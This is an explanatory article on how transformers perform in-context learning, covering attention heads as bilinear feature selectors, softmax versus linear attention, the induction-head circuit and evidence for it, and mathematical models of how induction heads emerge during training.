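# How transformers learn from their prompts: mechanistic accounts and attention as a learned selector of features

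## What in-context learning is and what an attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, when used as a language model, predicts the next one. Training sets its weights, which then stay fixed, but information in the prompt can still improve its predictions. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a language model will often translate the next word on the list.

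An earlier token can influence a later prediction only through attention, because the feedforward parts of a transformer, known as MLP blocks, process each position separately. Mechanistic accounts of in-context learning therefore concentrate on the attention layers, and within them on the query-key product, which determines how strongly each token draws on each other token. Whether this product is a learned selector depends on what "select" means, and the word can mean at least three things.

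### Two measurements under one name

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two conceptions of in-context learning. One, which they trace to Kaplan and colleagues, is based on loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Later tokens are easier to predict than early ones, so loss falls along the context. Their score for in-context learning is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token contexts, and by the 50th the language and kind of document are usually clear. They call these two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices leave their conclusions unchanged. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.69 would mean that the model gives the correct token about twice the probability at the 500th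 position as at the 50th, in geometric average.

The other conception is few-shot learning, familiar from Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3. The prompt shows several solved instances of a task and then an unsolved one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give the model ten input-output pairs followed by a new input, and measure how often it produces the right output. They test 19 natural-language tasks with 100 prompts each.

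Both the loss score and few-shot accuracy fit the definition, but they can differ. A name on the first page of a story makes the same name easier to predict on the second, even though there is no task to perform. And if every word is a single token, ten word pairs with their separators take up perhaps forty or fifty tokens, so the demonstration ends at about the point where the loss measurement starts. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two metrics in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters by disabling selected attention heads, the units that determine what each position reads. In models above 345 million parameters, the loss score worsened more when they disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different group of heads. They conclude that the two metrics "measure two very different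 things". A claim that some mechanism explains in-context learning is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which metric was used.

### One head, step by step

The model represents each token as a vector. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a layer first replaces h with h + Attn(h), then adds the output of the MLP block to the result. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

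A feature is a property of the token that the model represents in this vector. Barez and colleagues define the term broadly, as any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Much of the work on attention defines a feature more narrowly, as a direction. The vector for "Paris" might then contain some amount each of a place-name direction, a French direction and a capital-letter direction, added together.

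*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of what a head does with these vectors. A reading token at position i, with vector x_i, may read the tokens at positions j up to and including i.

1. The head computes a query from the reading token, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key from each token it may read, k_j = W_K x_j.
2. The score of a pair is the dot product s_ij = q_i · k_j. (Most models also divide by the square root of the head's width, which only rescales the scores.)
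3. Softmax turns the scores into weights: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). They are positive and sum to one.
4. The head computes a value from each token, v_j = W_V x_j, and mixes the values by weight: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result, W_O r_i, to the residual stream at position i.

Attention scores can be written without separate queries and keys. Substituting the first step into the second gives s_ij = x_i^T W x_j, where W = W_Q^T W_K is the query-key product. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. Similarly, W_O and W_V combine into one output-value map, which determines the head's output once the attention weights are set.

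Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. If one records the attention weights from a run of a transformer without MLP blocks and holds them fixed, the rest of the model is a linear function of the tokens. The separation also limits what a head can do, as they found in the weights of one-layer models. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because no part of the head handles all three words at once. The query-key product only handles the pairing of "keep" with "in" or "at", and the output-value map only handles what "keep" contributes to the next word.

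### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Now write each token's vector as a sum of features, x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) u_a, where u_a is the direction of feature a and f_a(i) is the strength of that feature at position i. Multiplying out the score gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) · G_ab · f_b(j), where G_ab = u_a^T W u_b.

If the features lie along the coordinate axes, G_ab is the entry of W in row a and column b. Each entry is the weight on a pair of features, one from the reading token and one from the token being read. A positive entry raises the score when both features are present, and a negative entry lowers it.

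In trained models the features need not lie along the axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically. So the raw entries of W mean little unless we know the features' directions. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) contains this expansion for such features, with extra terms for biases. The feature strengths in the expansion change with every prompt, while the pair weights are fixed once the head is trained.

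Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, computed the terms for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, "Aunt Mary Sue" appears early and "Aunt Mary" comes last. "Mary" features at the reading position paired with "token after Mary" features at the position being read, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the two positions paired with each other. Pairs that mixed the two, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) adds the output-value side, so that each term becomes a rule in which one feature at the current position and another at an earlier position make some output feature more or less likely.

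One head can keep only a limited number of feature pairs apart, because W passes through the head's own space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and its rank cannot exceed that number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examined this limit in a toy model, a deliberately simplified network or task in which the computation can be analysed fully. A single head had to find which of sixteen tokens shared two hidden variables with a selector token. When both variables fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions, the matrix G was strongly diagonal, meaning that each component of a variable paired with its own counterpart. Off-diagonal entries appeared when the variables did not fit. A sizeable entry in G may therefore arise because the head has too few dimensions, not because the two features are meaningfully related.

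Position complicates the formula slightly. Models that add a position vector p to each token have the score (x_i + p_i)^T W (x_j + p_j), which adds terms in x_i alone, in x_j alone and in neither. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) proves that appending a constant coordinate to every vector absorbs these terms and makes the score bilinear again. Rotary position schemes, common in recent models, are harder to handle. As Kamath and colleagues note, they make the linear maps themselves vary with position, so the score depends on information that the residual stream does not contain.

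### Softmax and linear attention

Suppose the reading token is "in", with the feature "place name likely next" at strength 2. Ignoring "in" itself, it can read three earlier tokens, "Paris", "seven" and "slowly". "Paris" has the feature "place name" at strength 1, the entry of G for this pair of features is 2, and all other relevant entries are zero. The scores are therefore 4, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, which sum to 56.6, so the softmax weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. With these weights, the head writes very nearly the value of "Paris".

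If "seven" also scores 4, the weight on "Paris" drops to about 0.50, even though its score has not changed. *LAWCAT* (2025), a paper on replacing softmax attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, attributes this competition to the normalisation over all keys, with the exponential sharply amplifying differences between scores. The weights depend only on these differences, so adding 1 to every score does not change them. Doubling the original scores to 8, 0 and 0 raises the weight on "Paris" to 0.999.

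Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, without the exponential. (Work on efficient models also uses this name for schemes that transform queries and keys separately before multiplying them.) With scores of 4, 0 and 0, it appears more selective than softmax because the irrelevant tokens get no weight. Adding 1 to every score changes the weights to 5, 1 and 1, which leaves "Paris" with only 71% of the total. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) derives linear attention as the first-order term in the Taylor series of softmax attention. For scores near zero, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, but at a score of 4, exp(s) is 54.6 and 1 + s is 5.

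Linear and softmax attention also differ in structure. The output of linear attention, Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j, can be regrouped as (Σ_j v_j k_j^T) q_i. The sum in parentheses doesn't depend on i, so linear attention compresses the whole context into one matrix, which is the same for every token that reads that context, and the query only multiplies it. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes an extreme case in which each head is so narrow that it passes on a single number. The linear head pools the context into one number shared by all queries, whereas the softmax head can retrieve a different number for each query.

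How much softmax matters depends on the task. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied sequences in which the answer depends on one token, placed at a random position and marked by a hidden direction. They proved that softmax attention can reach the lowest achievable error and that linear attention falls short of it. With limited training data, softmax is no longer optimal but still outperforms linear attention. Their model has no learnable query, so it is simpler than a real head. They also reproduce results from Shen and colleagues, who trained language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the alternatives to softmax did about as well on general language tests but worse on retrieval.

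By contrast, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that, with Gaussian inputs, the output of softmax attention converges to that of normalised linear attention as the prompt grows. This is plausible because, if keys are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, weighting them by exp(q · k) moves their mean to C q, which is linear in q. No token stands out, so averaging is sensible. Theorems about linear attention, including those that interpret it as a step of gradient descent, are therefore better justified for softmax models in this regime than in retrieval.

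### Three meanings of "selection"

In the plainest sense, selection means choosing positions. The softmax weights set how much of the head's output comes from each token, and the head computes them afresh for every prompt. For example, a head that puts 0.96 of its weight on "Paris" has selected that token's position.

Selection can also mean weighting features. Training sets these weights, the entries of G, and they stay the same for every prompt. The task of Duranthon and colleagues involves both kinds of selection. The model learns the marking direction in training, then uses that fixed direction to find a different position in each new sequence.

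In its most demanding sense, in-context learning means inferring from the prompt which features matter. For example, a prompt might label a red square "yes", a blue square "no" and a red circle "yes", then present a blue circle to be labelled. The labels depend on colour, so the answer is "no". If the blue square were instead labelled "yes" and the red circle "no", the labels would depend on shape. The objects and W are the same in both cases.

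A fixed matrix W can favour colour in one prompt and shape in the other because its effect depends on the reading token. Write the score as (W^T x_i) · x_j, where the vector W^T x_i acts as a list of weights on the features of the tokens read. If an earlier layer has written into x_i that colour matters, W can give colour a high weight. Otherwise, the head scores the objects identically in both prompts, and any inference about relevance has to happen elsewhere, for instance in the sum over values, where the labels enter. Calling the query-key product a selector of features therefore leaves open whether the product infers which features matter or only applies an inference made elsewhere.

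The three meanings also require different evidence. A map of attention weights on one prompt shows which positions a head weighted most heavily. The entries of G show which feature pairs training has given more weight. To show inference, an experimenter has to keep the objects fixed, change which feature decides the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

### Ablation and patching

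Experiments of this kind use two interventions. The first, ablation, removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the model needs the component, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other heads may compensate.

Patching replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from a run on another input. If the output changes to match the other input, the vector carries information that determines the output.

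Yin and Steinhardt use a variant of patching to find heads that carry a function vector (also called a task vector), an internal vector that represents the task inferred from the prompt and steers the prediction. They average a head's output over well-formed prompts for one task, insert the average into prompts with shuffled example labels, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

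## Induction heads in two-layer attention-only models

The induction head comes from a December 2021 study by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who analysed deliberately small language models: transformers with no MLP blocks and at most two attention layers. In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues, largely the same group, hypothesised that the same mechanism produces most in-context learning in large models too. Barez and colleagues place this work among the studies that extended the analysis of circuits (small groups of components that jointly perform a computation) from vision models to language models. The 2021 and 2022 papers introduced the induction-head account but do not reflect the current state of the evidence.

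### What one layer can learn

A transformer without attention layers can only turn each token's vector directly into logits, the scores that a final softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. At best, it learns which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Each head in a single attention layer adds a term to the logits. Because the query-key product and the output-value map are separable, Elhage and colleagues could multiply each out into a table over the whole vocabulary. The query-key table gives the score for every pairing of a reading token with a token it might read. The output-value table shows how much reading a given token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

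Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first can be anywhere earlier in the text and the other two are adjacent. In one of the authors' examples, "Israel" is followed at some later point by "K" and then "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The query-key table makes "K" attend to "Israel", and the output-value table makes "Israel" raise the logit of "nes".

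Most heads in their one-layer model specialised in copying. By their measure, 10 of the 12 had an output-value map that tended to raise the logit of whatever token the head read. The query-key product limited this copying to places where the token was a plausible continuation. This copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, because a token that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again. But the model must have learned in training which tokens can plausibly follow which.

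A one-layer model cannot determine from the prompt which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the prompts are A B C A and A C B A, where each letter is one token. If the pattern repeats, the next token should be B in the first prompt and C in the second. Without position information, the final A's attention scores for B and C are the same in both prompts, because each score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens involved. The head therefore produces the same output for both prompts, and at least one prediction must be wrong. Position information would let the head favour the token two places back, for example, but the right place depends on where the earlier A was, and the score between the final A and another token cannot take that into account.

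### The circuit on A B C A

In a two-layer model, the second layer can read vectors that the first layer has already added to. The induction circuit uses this to store information about the third token in the second token's vector.

1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, reads the token immediately before each position and writes that token's identity into the vector there. The vector for B now represents two facts, that the token is B and that its predecessor was A.
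2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, computes its query from the identity of the current token and its keys from the stored predecessors. At the final A, the score is high wherever the stored predecessor is A.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and nearly all the weight falls on B.
4. The output-value map raises the logit of the token read, so the model predicts B.

Suppose that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. Models of this kind usually have a special token at the start of the text, which serves as the predecessor of the first A. Leaving that token itself out of the count, there are four positions:

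| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score with the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start of text | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The exponential of 5 is about 148.4, so B gets a weight of 148.4/151.4, or 0.98. If the output-value map raises the logit of a token by 4 when the head puts all its weight on that token, the odds of B against C increase by a factor of about 49. The match score must be higher in a longer text. Among 512 positions with one match, a score of 5 would give B a weight of only 0.23, and a score of about 10 would restore it to 0.98.

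The second head's query-key product thus matches the final A with the B at position 2. It does not match the final A with the earlier A, since that pair scores 0 in the table. B's identity affects only what the head copies, not the score.

The algebra shows where the extra information enters. Let e_j be the initial vector of the token at position j, and let M be the output-value map of a previous-token head that puts all its weight on the preceding token. After the first layer, the vector at position j is e_j + M e_{j−1}. Ignoring what the first layer has added on the reading side, the second head's score is

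s_ij = e_i^T W e_j + e_i^T W M e_{j−1}.

The first term is the ordinary score available to a one-layer model. The second compares the reading token with the token before the one being read. In an induction head the second term dominates, and the matrix WM gives a high value when those two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. Heads can also compose through queries, which likewise changes where the later head reads, or through values, which changes what it moves.

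Training has given a large weight to the feature pair "this token is A" at the position the head attends from and "the previous token was A" at the position it attends to, and similarly for every other token. Together, these weights form a general test for sameness that applies even to tokens that never occurred together in training. The test is approximate because a head with 64 dimensions cannot fully separate 50,000 tokens.

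The minimal circuit therefore selects positions anew for each prompt, using feature weights fixed during training. It doesn't need to determine the relevant feature from the prompt, because that feature is always the identity of the preceding token.

### Evidence that trained models contain the circuit

Elhage and colleagues first looked for the circuit in the weights of a trained two-layer model. One first-layer head read mainly the previous token, and several second-layer heads took their keys from its output. For those second-layer heads, the matrix that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as expected of a matrix that matches identical tokens. Their output-value maps also had positive eigenvalues, which is a sign of copying. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these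 heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues. They caution that the eigenvalues show copying only on average, because a matrix with all-positive eigenvalues can still cause some tokens to lower their own logits.

The researchers next gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so nothing it had learned about English could help. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. When there was no previous occurrence, they attended to the start token and copied almost nothing from it.

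An attention map of this behaviour shows that the final A attends to B, but not that the earlier A determined that choice. Methods that measure importance by gradients can also miss the earlier A's role, since softmax is nearly flat once one token has almost all the weight.

The authors later found an error in the software they used to make their diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that reads the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

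In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how well simple rules describe these heads. His group trained its own two-layer attention-only models, replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version, and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing the head. For the previous-token head, a rule that always read the token before avoided 99% of the rise in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule that read exact matches, and otherwise the first token, avoided about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. Even in a toy model, the two rules together miss about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes.

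Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their positions into the current token's vector. The induction head then attends to the position after each copy. On A B C A, both mechanisms pair the final A with B, but the first mechanism's query-key product matches token identities and the second's matches positions. We therefore can't tell which features a head used just from the pair it selects.

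### From one circuit to most in-context learning

The eigenvalue analysis is much harder in large models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour. On repeated random tokens, it must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They trained 34 models, once each, and searched for such heads throughout training. These were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP blocks, on two datasets; six full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters; and a few with a modified architecture.

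In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The rise happened roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, somewhat earlier in the small models. Over 75% of the final amount of in-context learning formed in this window.

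Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Individual predictions changed as the mechanism would lead one to expect. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already occurred. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". (Why the circuit forms so suddenly is a question that researchers later took up in minimal tasks they could solve mathematically.)

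The timing alone does not establish cause and effect. The authors suggest that models may first learn to combine layers at this point, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. The timing is also weaker evidence for the full-scale models, because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training, compared with 200 for the small ones.

Another difficulty is that the score after the change is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Large models are better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Some of that advantage may be knowledge of the world, which reduces what a model needs to learn from the prompt. But the score begins at the 50th token, so it leaves out any improvement in how large models use the first few dozen. Explaining the score in large models therefore does not necessarily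 explain what makes them better at using a prompt.

### Changing the keys and removing the heads

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head needs two layers only because its keys have to contain information about the preceding token. So they built models in which each head mixes the two keys directly:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these "smeared" keys, a single layer can do what normally takes two. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper ones might acquire it sooner. Both happened. The one-layer model went through the abrupt change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than its unmodified counterpart.

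This is good evidence about the query-key product in particular, since the modification affects only the keys. Letting the attention score depend on the preceding token was enough to produce the jump. The authors conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They add that large models may have further mechanisms, and that the mechanism may change later in training.

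The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In the main version of the experiment, researchers ran a model once and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and one head's output set to zero. This measures the head's effect on the prediction, either directly or through the values of later heads, but not its effect on where later heads attend. It would therefore understate the importance of the previous-token head, which mainly supplies the induction head's keys.

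In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The proposed explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary statistics and from the context. When removing a head weakens prediction from ordinary statistics, the context accounts for more of the model's remaining success.

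The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks. Removing a head may disrupt an MLP block by shifting its usual input, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP block that draws on two heads may also work well enough with one, which would make each head look unimportant. There are no ablations for the full-scale models. The compute required grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute.

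Olsson and colleagues graded their own case as follows, taking the best evidence they had for each claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

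The grade in the bottom right-hand corner looks generous because it rests on the coincidence in training, for which there are few snapshots. The authors rate the architectural experiment as weak evidence for large models and describe their remaining arguments there as based on plausibility or analogy. The rival explanation they find most compelling is that large models have room for many kinds of composed heads, which may all form at the same time. If so, the ones that are not induction heads could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

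### Is copying the same as learning a task?

The correct completion of "sea → mer, sky → ciel, dog →" is the French word for "dog", which does not appear in the prompt. If every word and arrow is one token, an exact induction head at the last arrow would attend to the tokens that followed earlier arrows and promote "mer" and "ciel". That might help the model answer in French, but both words are wrong. Repeating a sequence and learning a task from examples seem to be different abilities, so explaining the first does not automatically explain the second.

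Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast in *In-Context Language Learning*. They argue that retrieving one relevant example is a simple form of learning, while language models produce structured text and code by recombining fragments of the prompt. They describe the work on induction heads as treating in-context learning as "string manipulation".

Olsson and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that the matching can be approximate. A head might find something similar to A earlier in the text and promote something similar to what followed it, rather than finding an exact A and copying the exact B. They looked for this behaviour in heads of their 13-billion-parameter model that also passed the test on random tokens.

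One of these heads took part in translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next, even where the word order differed. On random tokens it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. It also did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. The authors guess that later layers process its output further, so the head may find the relevant word without translating it.

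Another head handled an artificial classification task. Each line of the prompt had two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon before each label, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. An even spread over four equally common categories would have put about 25% there. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", not "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with it.

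This kind of generalisation is natural for the query-key product because it compares vectors rather than tokens. By the time a later layer computes its scores, earlier layers may have given "January" and "April" a common feature. The same matching would then pair lines by category. Exact copying would be a special case, just as copying an English sentence is a trivial case of translation. The authors could not confirm this in the weights because they could not reverse-engineer heads in large models with MLP blocks, so they claim only that these examples make the hypothesis plausible.

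If approximate matching only requires A and A* to be "similar in some space", then almost any use of an earlier example can count as induction, and much of what needs explaining is how the model arrives at that space. In the classification task, the head selects positions by abstract features, which goes well beyond literal copying. But both words always determine the label, so the experiment does not test whether the model can infer from the prompt which features are relevant.

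Akyürek and colleagues found some support for a broader role. They trained models on strings from randomly generated formal languages and tested them on languages not seen in training. The transformers developed "n-gram heads", which extend induction heads by matching several preceding tokens at once. The transformers' predictions were close to those of a model that counts which tokens follow each short sequence in the prompt. Building n-gram heads into models with 340 million parameters reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. Here an induction-like selector helps the model estimate a whole distribution rather than only repeat one earlier example. However, these heads still match strings of tokens, and a list of translations requires more than that.

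The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss because it covers every way context improves prediction, and they acknowledge that it does not isolate particular behaviours. Their ablations did not measure accuracy on few-shot tasks, and Yin and Steinhardt later found that this accuracy depends mainly on other heads.

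## How training produces an induction head: minimal tasks solved mathematically

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear abruptly during training, but their models were too large for them to work out why. Removing a head from a finished model doesn't answer this because it only shows that the model needs the head at that stage, as Barez and colleagues point out. Several groups have since used tasks and models small enough to follow the relevant weights through training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) works out one such case in detail.

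### A list of pairs and a query

Each sequence in their task lists N items, each followed by a label, and ends by repeating one of the items. With two pairs it might read A 1 B 2 A, and the correct answer is 1. The pairings change with every sequence, so the model gains nothing by memorising them.

They first trained an ordinary attention-only transformer, with two layers and one head per layer, on lists of eight pairs. They then expressed each weight matrix in terms of the token and position vectors and the versions of those vectors that each head writes. In these terms, a single stripe dominated each matrix. The stripe in the first layer's query-key product paired each position with the one before it. The stripe in the second layer's query-key product paired the current token with the token that the first head had retrieved. The stripe in the output layer paired the token that the second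 head had retrieved with the same token in the vocabulary. This is the circuit from the previous section, and the stripes suggest that roughly one number per matrix might describe it.

To turn this into a proof, they changed the task and the architecture:

- Items and labels are random vectors of D numbers, drawn anew for every sequence.
- Each item has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. A fixed matrix M performs the swap, so the model can learn to connect a label with its item. The query has no position vector.
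- Each head appends its output to the residual vector instead of adding it, so old and new information cannot interfere.
- A single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, and the heads have no value or output matrices.

The resulting model has 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct label's vector.

### From thousands of weights to three

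Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The proof concerns the gradient averaged over all possible sequences. It assumes that the weights start at zero and that the data have no preferred direction, meaning that rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way gives an equally likely sequence. It assumes the same of the position vectors.

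One D × D block of the gradient, G, changes how a head compares one token vector with another. Rotating the data doesn't change its distribution, so it can't change G. But the network's equations show that a rotation E turns G into E G E^T. G must therefore equal E G E^T for every rotation E, which is possible only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Blocks that compare a token vector with a position vector must be zero, because reversing the sign of every position vector would reverse the block's sign but must also leave the block unchanged. Blocks that compare two positions can contain a multiple of the identity and a multiple of M. This leaves 3 free parameters in the first query-key product, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Zero weights have this form and every gradient step preserves it, so training that starts from zero stays in a 19-dimensional subspace.

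A multiple of the identity gives x^T(βI)y = β(x · y), which measures how similar two vectors are. So if no direction in the data is special, all a head can learn about a pair of token vectors is how strongly to respond to their similarity. This may partly explain why Elhage and colleagues found a general test for sameness in the weights of a trained language model, although English is far less symmetrical than random vectors.

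The proof uses exact averages, but training on random batches also ended at weights with the predicted form. Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, in the first layer.
- β makes the query attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it, in the second layer.
- γ makes the output layer pass on the label that the second head retrieved.

When the researchers trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve and the circuit formed slightly sooner.

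### The plateau and the drop

A circuit with three parts does little until all three work, so its effect on the output resembles a product. Suppose a model's output is a · b · c, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc) · bc, which is tiny while b and c are small. Likewise, b and c each change slowly while the other two factors are small.

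If all three numbers start at 0.01, they take about 90 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.499. They take about 8 more units to reach 0.5 and then less than 2 to reach 0.9, where the loss is 0.04. Each number grows smoothly, but the loss depends only on their product. If we hold b and c fixed at 1 and train only a, the plateau disappears and a approaches 1 exponentially.

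The loss in the induction task behaves similarly. Muşat and colleagues derived it for the three-number model with two further assumptions, that all the vectors are orthogonal with length one and that the query always repeats the last item:

L = 1 − 2γ · s/(s + 2N − 1) + γ² · (s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²,

where s = exp(β · e^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)).

The fraction inside the exponential is the first head's attention from the last label to its item. The fraction s/(s + 2N − 1) is the second head's attention from the query to the correct label. With 16 pairs and γ at 1, the loss is 0.969 when α and β are both zero. Raising α alone to 10 leaves the loss at 0.969, and raising β alone to 5 lowers it only to 0.958, but doing both lowers it to 0.03.

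The three numbers grow at different rates. Even untrained heads return an average of everything they can read, which includes the correct label, so γ can start growing at once. It reaches one half after a time proportional to N. The gradient for β is smaller by another factor of N, because the untrained first head spreads its attention over the whole list and the last label retrieves only a small part of its own item. So β takes a time proportional to N². The gradient for α is proportional to β, so α emerges last, also in a time proportional to N². This means that the previous-token head forms last, even though it comes first in the circuit.

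With long lists, the equations simplify during the plateau. To a good approximation, α equals β²/2 and β grows at the rate e^(β²/2)/(2N²). Growth in β strengthens α, which makes β grow faster. On this approximation, about 95% of the plateau has passed by the time β reaches 2, and the loss has barely moved.

If this law holds, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time before the circuit appears. Muşat and colleagues confirmed the law numerically, but only in the three-number model. The law also assumes a fixed learning rate, so that a gradient of size 1/N² produces a step proportional to 1/N². It may not hold for most language models, because they train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

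### Two models from 2023

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (2023), Gautam Reddy had already modelled an induction head with three parameters that set the attention scores directly. According to Muşat and colleagues, these parameters correspond exactly to α, β and γ. Reddy assumed this form, and the later proof derives it from gradient descent.

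*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treats weight matrices as associative memories. Each matrix is a sum of terms v u^T, and multiplying it by a stored vector u returns approximately the paired v, provided the stored vectors are nearly orthogonal. In an induction head, the query-key product links each token to the version of that token that the previous-token head writes. The paper shows that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps, but its analysis trains the components in stages, so it cannot capture how components that learn together delay one another.

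### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this interaction experimentally. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on prompts containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a randomly chosen label. Each prompt ended with a query image of one of the two characters. For a long time the models did no better than guessing between the two labels in the prompt, but then the loss dropped and accuracy reached 99.99%.

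The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning that they held those parts in their ideal working state from the first step. Any remaining abruptness had to come from the parts still learning. They did this in a network with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
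| Where the previous-token head attends | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head, including what it writes | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The previous-token head and the match between query and key | Smooth exponential decline |

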